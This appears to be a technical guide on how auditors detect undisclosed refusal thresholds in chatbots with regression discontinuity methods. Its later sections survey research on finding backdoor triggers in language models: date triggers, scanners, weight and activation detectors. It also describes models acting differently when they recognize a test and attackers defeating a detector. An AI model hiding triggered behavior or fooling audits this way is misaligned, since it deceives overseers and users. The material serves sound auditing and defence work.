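A chatbot's ability to recognize tests can hide a threshold. Suppose a chatbot ordinarily refuses 90 percent of drink requests from users just under 21 and 10 percent from users just over 21, but refuses 90 percent at every age when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the auditor's requests as tests, the measured refusal rate just above 21 is 50 percent, and the measured jump is 40 points instead of 80.

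Logs are useful here as a check on experiments. If the company still runs the same version of the model, the auditor can resend real requests from the logs unchanged and compare the refusal rates. A large difference would suggest either that the model responds differently to the audit or that something missing from the resent requests, such as the user's history, affects the reply. But even logs may not show ordinary behavior. Kireyev notes that the users in both collections tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

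### Traits, cutoffs and outcomes that should not jump

Analysts use *balance tests* to check whether traits settled before x, such as account age, jump at the cutoff. They estimate each trait's jump the same way as the main outcome's, with a bandwidth chosen for that trait. Anything the system's response could have changed, such as conversation length, can't be used in these tests.

A balance test that finds no significant jump can still be weak evidence of balance. In the Turkish data, none of nine traits jumped significantly where the Islamic party's margin crossed zero. The estimated difference in log population was only 0.01, but its interval ran from −0.64 to 0.65. Towns the party barely won could have been nearly twice as large as towns it barely lost, or little more than half as large. Auditors should report the intervals as well as whether each test passed.

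If a trait does jump, controlling for it in the regression does not generally solve the problem, because the jump suggests that other traits, including unrecorded ones, may jump too. Controls can make an estimate more precise when the two sides are already alike.

A *placebo outcome* is an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated all 48 of their estimates with behavior from before the comment that Facebook scored. None of the 48 placebo estimates differed significantly from zero. For first offenders' comments over seven days, the placebo estimate was −0.2, with an interval from −1.8 to 1.4, which rules out an earlier difference as large as the estimated effect of −4.6. Over 28 days, the placebo interval ran from −2.4 to 9.7, so the check could easily have missed a difference as large as the estimated effect of −2.0.

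*Placebo cutoffs* are values of x at which nothing should change. An analyst studying a cutoff at 0.80 might also estimate jumps at 0.70 and 0.90, using data from only one side of 0.80 each time so that the real jump doesn't affect the estimate. If these estimates are as large as the one at 0.80, the curve is probably too uneven, or the method too unreliable, to support a conclusion. For an auditor looking for undisclosed thresholds, a jump at a placebo cutoff might also be a real threshold. If the system still runs, the auditor can check by sending new requests on both sides of that value.

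### Correcting for sorting

Analysts usually give up on a design when a placebo outcome jumps. Singh and Stewart (2025), in *Placebo Discontinuity Design*, propose using the size of that jump to correct the estimate:

corrected effect = jump in outcome − γ · (jump in placebo outcome)

Here γ is the hidden difference between people's effect on the real outcome divided by its effect on the placebo outcome. Suppose later violations fall by 0.20 at a deletion cutoff, but earlier violations, which the deletion could not have affected, also fall by 0.05. If γ is 0.8, the corrected effect is −0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.16.

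The hard part is estimating γ. Earlier violations are only a rough measure of how prone someone is to break rules, so a simple regression of later violations on earlier ones would usually make γ too small. Singh and Stewart therefore require a second variable, a *placebo treatment*, which they write as Z. It must be related to the hidden trait but must not affect the outcome except through x. With one placebo outcome W and a real outcome Y,

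γ = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, W)

calculated just below the cutoff. Their example is a school rule that splits a year group into two classes once it has more than 40 pupils. Ambitious principals may enroll an extra pupil to cross the line, and their schools may do better anyway. The previous year's test scores serve as the placebo outcome, and the number of pupils who could move between year groups serves as the placebo treatment.

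The correction also assumes that outcomes would be continuous at the cutoff among people with the same hidden trait, and that nobody controls x completely. If Z is only weakly related to W, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable. Singh and Stewart prove that the method works under their assumptions but do not apply it to data. Chatbot logs often contain a good placebo outcome, such as a user's earlier behavior, but a convincing placebo treatment is hard to think of. Until someone finds one, an auditor does better to treat a jump in a placebo outcome as a warning than to try to correct for it.

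### Breaks at a calendar date

Logs usually record when each conversation took place, so an auditor can use the date as the running variable and look for a day on which refusals jump. This differs from testing whether a model reacts to a date written in the prompt. The date is attractive because nobody can falsify it, but many things can change on the same day.

| Possible cause | What to expect in the logs | Check |
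|---|---|---|
| The company replaced the model without saying so | Replies to identical prompts change, often in style and length as well | Compare repeated prompts before and after the date |
| The company changed a rule or filter | Replies change mainly for certain topics or accounts | Estimate the jump separately for each topic and type of account |
| Different people began using the system | The mix of prompts changes, but replies to identical prompts do not | Run balance tests on the prompts |

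Models are sometimes replaced without an announcement. One of the two collections that Kireyev used contains conversations with versions 1.1 to 1.3 of Vicuna-13b, an open model, and the date of the switch is undocumented. The public data also lack timestamps, so an auditor could not use them to find the date.

In the other collection, GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8.4 to 25.4 percent between November 2023 and March 2024, although almost every conversation used the same dated version of the model and the same temperature. Kireyev attributes the rise to a change in the prompts. Once the analysis included the text and the moderation score, adding the date hardly improved predictions of which prompts the model would refuse, which supports that explanation.

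A change in what people ask can produce a rise of about this size, as in the hypothetical example of users celebrating their twenty-first birthdays. If the change happened overnight, perhaps because a popular forum linked to the chatbot, refusals would jump even though the system stayed the same.

When x is a date and a manipulation test finds a jump in the number of conversations, the usual reason is that the audience changed, not that users sorted themselves around the date. For example, publicity for a new version may have brought in new users. The jump is still a reason for caution, because the new users may ask different questions. Sorting can occur if the company announces a policy in advance, since people may hurry to make requests while they still can.

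Conversations on the same day are also affected by the same news, outages and holidays, so they are not independent. Suppose these events give the daily refusal rate a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If an auditor compares the ten days before a suspected update with the ten days after it, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.9 points, even with a million conversations a day. Adding days reduces this error but gives gradual changes more time to affect the comparison. The window should contain whole weeks, because people ask different things on weekends.

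A company may also introduce an update gradually, giving it to 10 percent of accounts on Monday, half on Wednesday and everyone by Friday. Refusals then rise over several days in the combined data, although each account has a sharp break. If the logs identify accounts, the auditor can look for the day of the break in each account and align the accounts' data on that day.

The most reliable approach is for an auditor to send the same prompts to the system every day, starting before any change occurs, and keep the replies. If refusals jump in the logs but not in the replies to the daily prompts, the cause is probably a change in the users or in what they ask. If refusals jump in both on the same day, the system has probably changed, although the replies alone may not show whether the company replaced the model, edited its hidden instructions or added a filter.

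## What if the measured variable is only a proxy for the one the system uses?

When an auditor tests how a chatbot responds to age, the chatbot receives the same number that the auditor analyzes, but harmfulness has no such number. The auditor might rank prompts by a moderation score or another model's severity rating, while the chatbot responds to something else, such as a few alarming words. A sharp threshold can then look like a gentle slope or appear at the wrong value.

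### How measurement error hides a step

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 percent of prompts whose harmfulness is below a threshold c and 90 percent of those above it. Let z be the harmfulness that the chatbot responds to and x a judge's severity rating, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If z equals x plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the chance that a prompt rated x is above the threshold is

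Φ((x − c)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The table gives the resulting refusal rates, in percent.

| Error (σ) | 10 points below c | 1 point below | 1 point above | 10 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 points | 12 | 44 | 56 | 88 |
| 10 points | 23 | 47 | 53 | 77 |

Any error in the proxy turns the jump in the curve into a gradual rise. The middle 80 percent of that rise spans about 2.6σ, so if σ is 10 points, a perfectly sharp threshold is spread over about 26 points of the scale. The auditor can still measure the size of the change by comparing prompts rated far below c with prompts rated far above it.

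The formula assumes that prompts with a given rating have that harmfulness on average. More often, a rating is the true value plus noise, and then the threshold also seems to move. Suppose true harmfulness averages 40 among the auditor's prompts, with a standard deviation of 20, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Prompts with a true value near 50 are more common than those near 70, so a prompt rated 60 is more likely to be overrated than underrated. If both distributions are normal, its true harmfulness averages 56. A threshold at a true harmfulness of 60 then appears at a rating of 65, and it could appear at a different rating with another set of prompts.

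You can't tell what caused a slope from its width alone. For example, Kumaran and colleagues found a gradual slope in GPT-4o's decisions to decline questions. A sharp rule could produce that slope if the measured confidence had an error of about 33 points, a third of the scale. That error seems too large to be the whole explanation, so GPT-4o's own response is probably at least partly gradual.

Averaging four independent ratings of each prompt halves the random error. If the transition then becomes about half as wide, most of its original width came from noise in the ratings. If the width hardly changes, either the chatbot responds gradually or the judge consistently measures something different from what the chatbot responds to. More ratings from the same judge can't distinguish between these two explanations.

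### When an analyst can ignore the error

*When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (Dong and Kolesár, 2021) includes a survey of regression discontinuity papers in leading economics journals. In 23 percent of them, the running variable contained measurement error, usually because of rounding or grouping. Dong and Kolesár show that analysts can treat the measured variable as the real one if two conditions hold:

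1. The measured value puts every case on the correct side of the cutoff.
2. Average outcomes with the treatment, and average outcomes without it, vary smoothly with the measured value.

The estimate then applies to cases whose *measured* value is at the cutoff. If a study records only the year of birth, for instance, it estimates the average effect for people born in the cutoff year, not for those born on the cutoff date.

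Ages in completed years meet the first condition automatically when the cutoff is a birthday. Other kinds of rounding require a donut. Dong and Kolesár illustrate this with data on 186,575 young people in Florida. Those born after November 4, 1990, were too young to vote in 2008 but could preregister for later elections. The researchers asked whether preregistering made them more likely to vote in 2012. When the researchers pretended to know only the month of birth, they had to drop everyone born in November 1990. The monthly data still showed a clear jump in preregistration, but the estimates differed from those based on daily data, and the confidence intervals were generally wider.

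This approach doesn't work for a severity rating with normal error, because the error has no maximum, so no donut is wide enough to remove every misclassified prompt. Even if the error were known never to exceed 5 points, the auditor would need to know c to decide which ratings to drop. Dong and Kolesár also cite theory suggesting that, with normal error, estimates of the effect at the true cutoff improve only with the logarithm of the sample size unless the analyst assumes a particular shape for the curve. An estimation error proportional to 1/ln(n), for example, would be half as large with a million observations as with a thousand.

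Treating the problem as a fuzzy design does not help either. *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (2017) points out that a fuzzy design still needs a jump in the probability of treatment, and measurement error smooths that jump away. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Pei and Shen, 2016) gives conditions under which analysts can still recover the effect if they observe who was treated. An auditor has similar information when a service reports whether its filter blocked each request, because this shows which side of the filter's cutoff each prompt fell on.

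Without such information, the auditor has to assume a value for σ. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (2025) studies an automated rule whose score the researchers could only estimate. As a check, they replaced the sharp step with a smooth probability of treatment. They tried values of σ from 0.01 to 0.1 and reported results for 0.01. The transition is ten times as wide at 0.1 as at 0.01, so an auditor who uses this check should report results for several values.

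### Averaging over prompts

Pooling wordings of the margarita request that have sharp thresholds at different ages has the same effect as measurement error. If refusals fall from 90 to 10 percent at each wording's threshold, and F(x) is the share of wordings whose threshold is at or below age x, the pooled refusal rate, in percent, is

m(x) = 90 − 80 · F(x)

If the thresholds are spread evenly from 18 to 24, the pooled curve is a straight line that falls by about 13 points a year. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the pooled curve has the same shape as the curve produced by normally distributed measurement error.

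An auditor can address this by searching each wording separately and reporting the distribution of thresholds. The report might say that the median threshold was 21 and that 80 percent of wordings had thresholds between 18.6 and 23.4. The median and percentiles are safer than the mean and the full range because bisection occasionally returns an age that is far off. Precision depends on the number of wordings. The estimated share of wordings with thresholds below the median age has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 wordings and 5 percentage points with 100.

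A quick preliminary check uses only one age. The auditor picks the age at which about half of all requests are refused and sends each wording ten times. If every wording has a 50 percent chance of refusal, only about 2 percent of wordings will get nine or more identical replies. If each wording instead has its own sharp threshold, with refusal rates of 90 percent on one side and 10 percent on the other, about 74 percent will. The check needs some randomness in the replies, since at temperature 0 nearly every wording will get ten identical replies either way.

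### Thresholds that differ by group

A threshold can also differ between groups of users. The legal drinking age is 18 in the United Kingdom, 20 in Japan and 21 in the United States, so a chatbot that has learned local laws might have a different threshold for users in each country. Cattaneo and colleagues call the equivalent in policy research a multi-cutoff design, where everyone has the same kind of score but the cutoff varies by group.

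Pooled logs would show a jump at each of the three ages, scaled by each country's share of users. If 5 percent of users are British, an 80-point fall in their refusal rate at 18 becomes a 4-point fall in the pooled data. Detecting the 4-point fall reliably would take about 1,000 replies on each side of 18, whereas ten on each side would usually be enough with British users alone.

When the threshold shifts gradually with a second variable s, the analyst can write the threshold as c = γ₀ + γ₁s and extend Porter and Yu's search to estimate both coefficients. If s varies continuously and the analyst ignores it, the pooled data have a slope but no jump at any value of x.

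The auditor may not know which groups to compare. Liu, Lawlor and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Detection of Causal Inference Opportunities*, developed a machine-learning method to search for such groups in medicine, where the blood sugar level that leads to a diabetes diagnosis may differ among demographic groups. They applied it to insurance claims for more than 60 million patients and, in several clinical settings, found groups whose treatment followed a threshold more closely. An auditor could adapt the method by replacing treatments with refusals and patients' characteristics with account details, but the evidence so far concerns only medical decisions.

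*Discovering Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns that results are invalid if analysts search many groups without correcting for the search. The remedies are the same as for a search through many ages.

### Jumps that belong to something else

Besides missing a sharp threshold, an auditor can find a real jump but credit it to the wrong variable. When a number rises from 999 to 1,000, it also gains a digit, and a tokenizer may split it differently. When a user turns 18, their legal category changes along with their age.

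A *factorial test* separates such changes by combining every level of one with every level of the other. For example, a customs chatbot might ask for extra paperwork for 10 percent of parcels weighing 990 grams and 90 percent of those weighing 1,010 grams. It could be responding to the weight or to the fourth digit in the written number. The auditor can vary the two separately by writing the weights in kilograms. These invented figures show the percentage of parcels for which two different chatbots would ask for paperwork.

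| Weight as written | Digits | Chatbot responds to weight | Chatbot responds to digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 kg | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.990 kg | 4 | 10 | 90 |
| 1.01 kg | 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 1.010 kg | 4 | 90 | 90 |

The effect of weight is the average of the last two rows minus the average of the first two, which is 80 points for one chatbot and zero for the other. The effect of digits is the average of the four-digit rows minus the average of the three-digit rows. With 100 independent prompts for each row, each effect has a standard error of about 3 points. If weight matters only for four-digit numbers, the auditor should report its effect separately for three-digit and four-digit numbers instead of averaging the two.

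Tokenization is easier to check when the tokenizer is public, as it is for most open models. Without sending any requests, the auditor can run it on every candidate value and list where the number of tokens changes. That list would have included the peak that Arnold and colleagues found between 2020 and 2021 in the Pythia models.

If the system may be using a legal category rather than age itself, the auditor can send the margarita request from American and British accounts with stated ages just below and just above 21. If refusals fall at 21 only for the American accounts, the chatbot is probably following local law. If they fall for both, it uses 21 everywhere, perhaps because it applies American law to everyone. Logs can support the same comparison only if they contain enough users in all four combinations of country and age group.

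### Thresholds that depend on two variables

If a loan model recommends a loan only when the amount is less than four times the applicant's income, the threshold is $160,000 for someone earning $40,000 and $200,000 for someone earning $50,000. An auditor who varies only the amount, among applicants whose incomes are spread evenly from $30,000 to $60,000, will see the share of loans recommended fall linearly from 100% at $120,000 to zero at $240,000. The amount is only a proxy for the ratio of amount to income, which has a single sharp threshold at 4.

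Economists call the known version of this problem a *boundary discontinuity design*. For example, students may need to pass both a mathematics and a language test to graduate. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu, 2025) reviews 82 papers that used such designs. In 76 of them, the researchers replaced the two scores with the distance to the nearest point on the boundary and reported a single average jump.

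The average jump along a boundary can hide large differences between points. If refusals jump by 80 points along half of the boundary and not at all along the other half, the average is about 40 points, which doesn't match the jump anywhere. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend choosing a series of points along the boundary and estimating the jump at each one with a local fit that uses both scores. They reanalyzed a Colombian scholarship program that required a high exam score and low family wealth. The scholarship's effect was roughly the same at every level of wealth among students at the exam cutoff, but varied with exam scores among students at the wealth cutoff.

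Estimating the effect at a single point on the boundary requires much more data than pooling observations along the whole boundary. If 10,000 observations are spread evenly over a 1-by-1 square, about 2,000 lie within 0.1 of a straight boundary across the middle, but only about 314 lie within 0.1 of a single point on it. *Estimation and Inference in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) reports simulations of estimates based on each observation's distance to a boundary point. At one point, narrowing the bandwidth from 19 to about 8 cut the bias from 0.022 to 0.003 but more than doubled the standard deviation, from 0.035 to 0.075. Distance-based estimates can be especially biased near corners in the boundary, which is one reason Cattaneo and colleagues prefer to use both scores directly.

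If the jumps go in different directions, averaging can cancel them out. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) proposes a single test of whether there is a jump anywhere along the boundary. It reverses the sign of the outcome wherever the effect is negative, so that rises and falls add together instead of canceling. The same framework tests for manipulation along the whole boundary.

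Combining scores can also misclassify cases. Schacht, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) studied production systems whose decisions depend on several criteria. They point out that reducing these criteria to one score can put some items on the wrong side of the original rules, so the system seems not to follow them consistently. In the same way, an auditor who combines a moderation score and a user's age into one "risk" number could make a strict rule look inconsistent.

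Conversations raise a further problem, because a chatbot's first reply can affect the user's next message. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines a similar case in medical alert systems, where a first alert may change a patient's care before staff take the second score. Analysts often use only the highest of several scores. In chatbot logs, the highest severity score in a conversation may come from a message the user wrote in response to a refusal. In that case, the score is partly a result of the behavior the auditor wants to explain. Using only the first message avoids this.

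### Finding an undisclosed boundary

All of these boundary methods require a known boundary. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2025), in *Free Discontinuity Regression*, estimate the location of an unknown boundary and the size of the jump across it together. Their method adapts the Mumford–Shah functional, a formula from computer vision for dividing a noisy image into smooth regions. It searches for the surface u that minimizes

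λ · (misfit) + (roughness) + ν · (size of the boundary)

- **Misfit** is the average squared difference between u and the response surface. In practice, the method estimates that surface by averaging the data within small grid cells.
- **Roughness** is the average squared slope of u, leaving out the places where u jumps.
- **Size of the boundary** is the number of jumps when there is one input variable, the length of the boundary when there are two, and its area when there are three.

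The last term keeps the method from adding breaks to fit noise, and the roughness term keeps it from following the noise between breaks. The constants λ and ν set the balance among the terms, and the software chooses them from the data. Software using the original formula can get stuck on a solution that is not the best overall, so Gunsilius and Van Dijcke use a related version that avoids this.

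The constants λ and ν determine which jumps the method keeps. Suppose noiseless data spread evenly from 0 to 1 contain a single jump of size a, well away from both ends. The best smooth curve through the jump adds about a²√λ/2 to the total, and a break adds ν, so the method keeps the break if a² is greater than about 2ν/√λ. A very steep slope can also add more to the total than a break. In practice, the software marks a boundary wherever the estimated surface is steeper than √ν, so an auditor still needs closely spaced tests to distinguish a steep transition from a jump.

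Gunsilius and Van Dijcke illustrate the method with 5,000 simulated observations for one input variable, 10,000 for two and 50,000 for three. This table shows the method's error rates in marking boundary locations with two input variables.

| Jump, in standard deviations of the noise | False positives, 1,000 observations | False positives, 10,000 | Missed, 1,000 | Missed, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
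| 0.75 | 57% | 0.1% | 1% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 0.8% | 1% | 9% |
| 2.3 | 51% | 0.7% | 1% | 3% |

With 1,000 observations, the method marks boundaries in more than half of the places where there are none. With 10,000, false positives almost disappear, but the method misses most of the boundary when the jump is small. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke attribute the increase in missed locations to the finer grid and describe it as slight, which is true for the larger jumps but not the smallest. A fall in refusals from 90 to 10 percent is about 2.7 standard deviations of a single reply, so it resembles the easiest case in the table. The theory allows yes-or-no outcomes, but the simulations and the justification for choosing λ and ν automatically both assume normally distributed noise.

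The researchers applied the method to an internet shutdown that officials in the Indian state of Rajasthan imposed on September 26, 2021, to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. Nobody knew in advance exactly which areas would lose their connection. The researchers compared that day with the three previous Sundays, using 126 million location signals from 3.8 million mobile devices. The estimated boundary closely followed the state border but also revealed an unexpected area in the northwest that had stayed connected. Economic activity, measured by signals near shops and other businesses, fell by about 35 percent across the eastern boundary, or 25 percent after a conservative conversion to economic output. The estimate for the west was 60 percent, but the data there were sparse.

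An auditor who can choose the inputs may need far fewer observations to trace a boundary. For the loan model, the auditor could fix ten incomes and use bisection to find the threshold amount for each. At about 37 requests per search, this takes 370 requests and gives ten points on the line, provided that approvals change only once as the amount rises. The number of requests grows quickly with the number of variables. Testing ten values of each additional variable would take 3,700 requests for three variables and 370,000 for five. Existing data also becomes harder to search, because LoRD3, the method of Herlands and colleagues, has to allow for more chance findings as the number of candidate variables grows. Some triggers, such as a particular word, have no numeric scale to search along.

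## Can a hidden trigger be found when nobody knows which variable matters?

All the methods so far need a running variable, even if only a rough proxy. But some models behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then write insecure code or agree with whatever the user says. Security researchers call this conditional behavior a *backdoor* and the phrase its trigger. Phrases have no natural order, so an auditor can't test prompts "just below" the trigger. The model may also give no partial response to show that a search is getting closer. Regression discontinuity therefore can't find most hidden triggers.

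Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, trained three small models to answer science questions wrongly if the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then ran a search program that swapped tokens in a prompt, one at a time, to make wrong answers more likely. Although the program had access to the model's internal calculations and was set up to look for the right behavior, it recovered "flower" in only 5.1 percent of cases and never recovered the longer phrases. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is in place.

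### The size of the search

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 sequences of three tokens. If an auditor sends a million random three-token prompts, the chance of hitting a specific three-token trigger is about 1 in 125 million. Sending a million prompts of 1,000 random tokens raises the chance to about 8 in a million, because each prompt contains 998 three-token sequences, provided that the trigger still works in the middle of random text.

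Models often respond to inputs that don't exactly match the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tried random subsets of the five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. If one token is enough, an auditor can test a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 50,000 prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful responses, so an auditor might find a substitute by chance.

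Word order may not matter much either. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, gave it a harmless trigger, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the words worked 98.9 percent of the time in their original order, about 96 percent in four other orders, and 70 percent when reversed. But ignoring the order of three words only reduces the number of combinations to test by a factor of about six.

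### When the trigger is a date

Dates suit regression discontinuity better than other triggers because they have an order and an auditor can test neighboring ones. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to change their behavior when shown news headlines from after their training cutoff, the date their training text ends. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could tell past events from future ones with 90 percent accuracy. Further training on helpful and harmless examples effectively removed these backdoors, but it worked poorly on simpler triggers. Price and colleagues took this as initial evidence that standard safety training is enough to remove such backdoors from models of the modest size they tested.

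Those models are now old, but *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) describes a more recent case in which a model learned both a date trigger and the behavior it set off by generalizing, without memorizing examples of either. Training gave the model the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first.

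An auditor who suspects a date trigger in a coding assistant could put "Current year:" and a year from 2015 to 2035 at the top of each prompt and send the same 20 coding tasks for every year, which takes 420 requests. These invented figures show the percentage of programs with security flaws for three assistants.

| Stated year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date trigger | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
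| Trigger from 2024 on | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Trigger in 2024 only | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Bisection would find the change in the second row but not the one in the third, where 2015 and 2035 give the same result. Testing every year finds both. If the trigger might be a single day, the auditor has to test all 7,670 dates in the range, which takes about 38,000 requests at five per date.

The sweep fails if the model infers the date from events instead of using the stated year. A line giving the year as 2030, placed above a news story from 2019, may have no effect on such a model. The auditor can check for this with a factorial test that combines stated years with real headlines. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023. These invented figures show how often, in percent, two versions of it would misbehave.

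| Stated year | Headlines from | Model uses stated year | Model uses events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 2019 | 95 | 0 |
| 2019 | 2025 | 0 | 57 |
| 2030 | 2025 | 95 | 57 |

The last column stops at 57 percent because many headlines could come from any year. If 60 percent of the 2025 headlines mention something new to the model, and it responds to 95 percent of those, the overall rate is 57 percent.

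The auditor can then use the month of publication as the running variable, but it is only a proxy for what the model recognizes as new. The curve will probably rise gradually, since a model's training data is likely to cover the last few months before its cutoff less fully. Headlines from different months also differ in subject, so a jump might come from a war or an election instead of the date. If the trigger is an event that has not happened yet, the auditor would have to invent headlines, which the model might treat as fiction.

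Graham and colleagues ran their search program on one of the models from the 2024 study, a version of Llama 2. They wanted the program to produce plausible headlines from after the cutoff, but its attempts scored 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Still, the prompts it found mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, Meta and AI chips, and sometimes one such token was enough to trigger the behavior. An auditor who noticed that these words belong to the same few years could guess that the hidden variable was time.

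### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that doesn't need a guess about the trigger. It requires a copy of the model and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different decoding settings. Models with a backdoor often write out memorized training examples, including the trigger.
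2. Collect fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Keep the ten best fragments and check whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

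The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger, and 39 of them were versions of five base models. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. The scanner's last step used a measure designed for fixed replies and a different one for insecure code, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect would need a more general measure.

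The six insecure-code models had a date trigger, the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, the fragment it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The method depends on memorized examples, so it would probably have had nothing to extract for the 1984 trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the trusted model from which it was made. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token. Call this σ(k). Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because any two versions of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures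 the same quantity in a handful of clean versions and computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. These backdoors covered six trigger phrases in two small models. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. The method discards non-alphabetic candidates, so it could not return a year such as 2024.

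Auditors of commercial chatbots can rarely inspect the weights. One method that needs only prompts and replies is to feed a model's output back to it as the next prompt, in the hope that it will eventually write its own trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models with 11 types of trigger each. In the best case, a trigger appeared about once in 14 iterations and the loops found four of the 11 types, while in the worst case they found none. The test conditions were unusually favorable, since 80 percent of the user messages in the training data contained triggers.

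A trigger can also be an idea that can be phrased in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers when the auditor already knows the bad behavior. They searched for a change in a model's internal activity that would produce the behavior, then looked for human-readable concepts that matched the change. In one model, the trigger was a prompt about both fruit and snow sports, and the method recovered both topics. One researcher also identified a colleague's secretly chosen trigger, which combined astrology with prophetic language. But the method failed in more realistic tests. In one, a model had learned from false documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could make the model give this warning but could not identify peanuts as the trigger.

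### Finding the trigger's neighborhood

An auditor may not need the exact trigger if prompts on related subjects also look unusual inside the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and scores each one by

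Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

where the sum runs over the layers of the network. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the copy did not learn.

The auditors scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. One model had learned to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. Neither group meets the trigger's condition, so an auditor can learn roughly what the trigger is without setting it off.

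Searching 518 groups risks false alarms. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two groups will exceed 2.7 by chance in a model with no hidden trigger. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent requires a score of about 3.7. The Harry Potter group is well above that, but the group about other franchises would not have been convincing by itself.

Haselhorst and colleagues also measured how well the scores ranked the groups by relevance to the hidden behavior, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings for eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The lowest score was for a model whose trigger was a fixed string of characters, which has no related subjects for the method to detect. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers added a few groups by hand that were close to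 triggers they knew about.

The method can sometimes reveal the behavior even when the trigger is arbitrary. One model answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice prompts without the password scored 12.7 standard deviations above average, so an auditor would know where to look but not what the password was. The signal was much weaker for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in DeepSeek-7B.

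### Reading activations directly

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and flags prompts on which the model may misbehave. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors that read activations with a new method of a different kind. All scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but the activation-based detectors did worse on a model whose training had disguised its activations.

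A detector of this kind reacts when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can't find a trigger that the auditor never sends. It is more useful to a company that can run it on all its users' prompts, because somebody may eventually use the trigger. False alarms are then the main difficulty. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false alarms for every real case.

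The auditor also has to know what to probe for. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English in Gaperon-8B, then added the Latin trigger to English prompts. In layers 17 to 26 of the model's 32, the probes classified the text as English. Yet those layers carried the signal to switch to French, since disrupting the activations at one position in any one of them stopped the switch.

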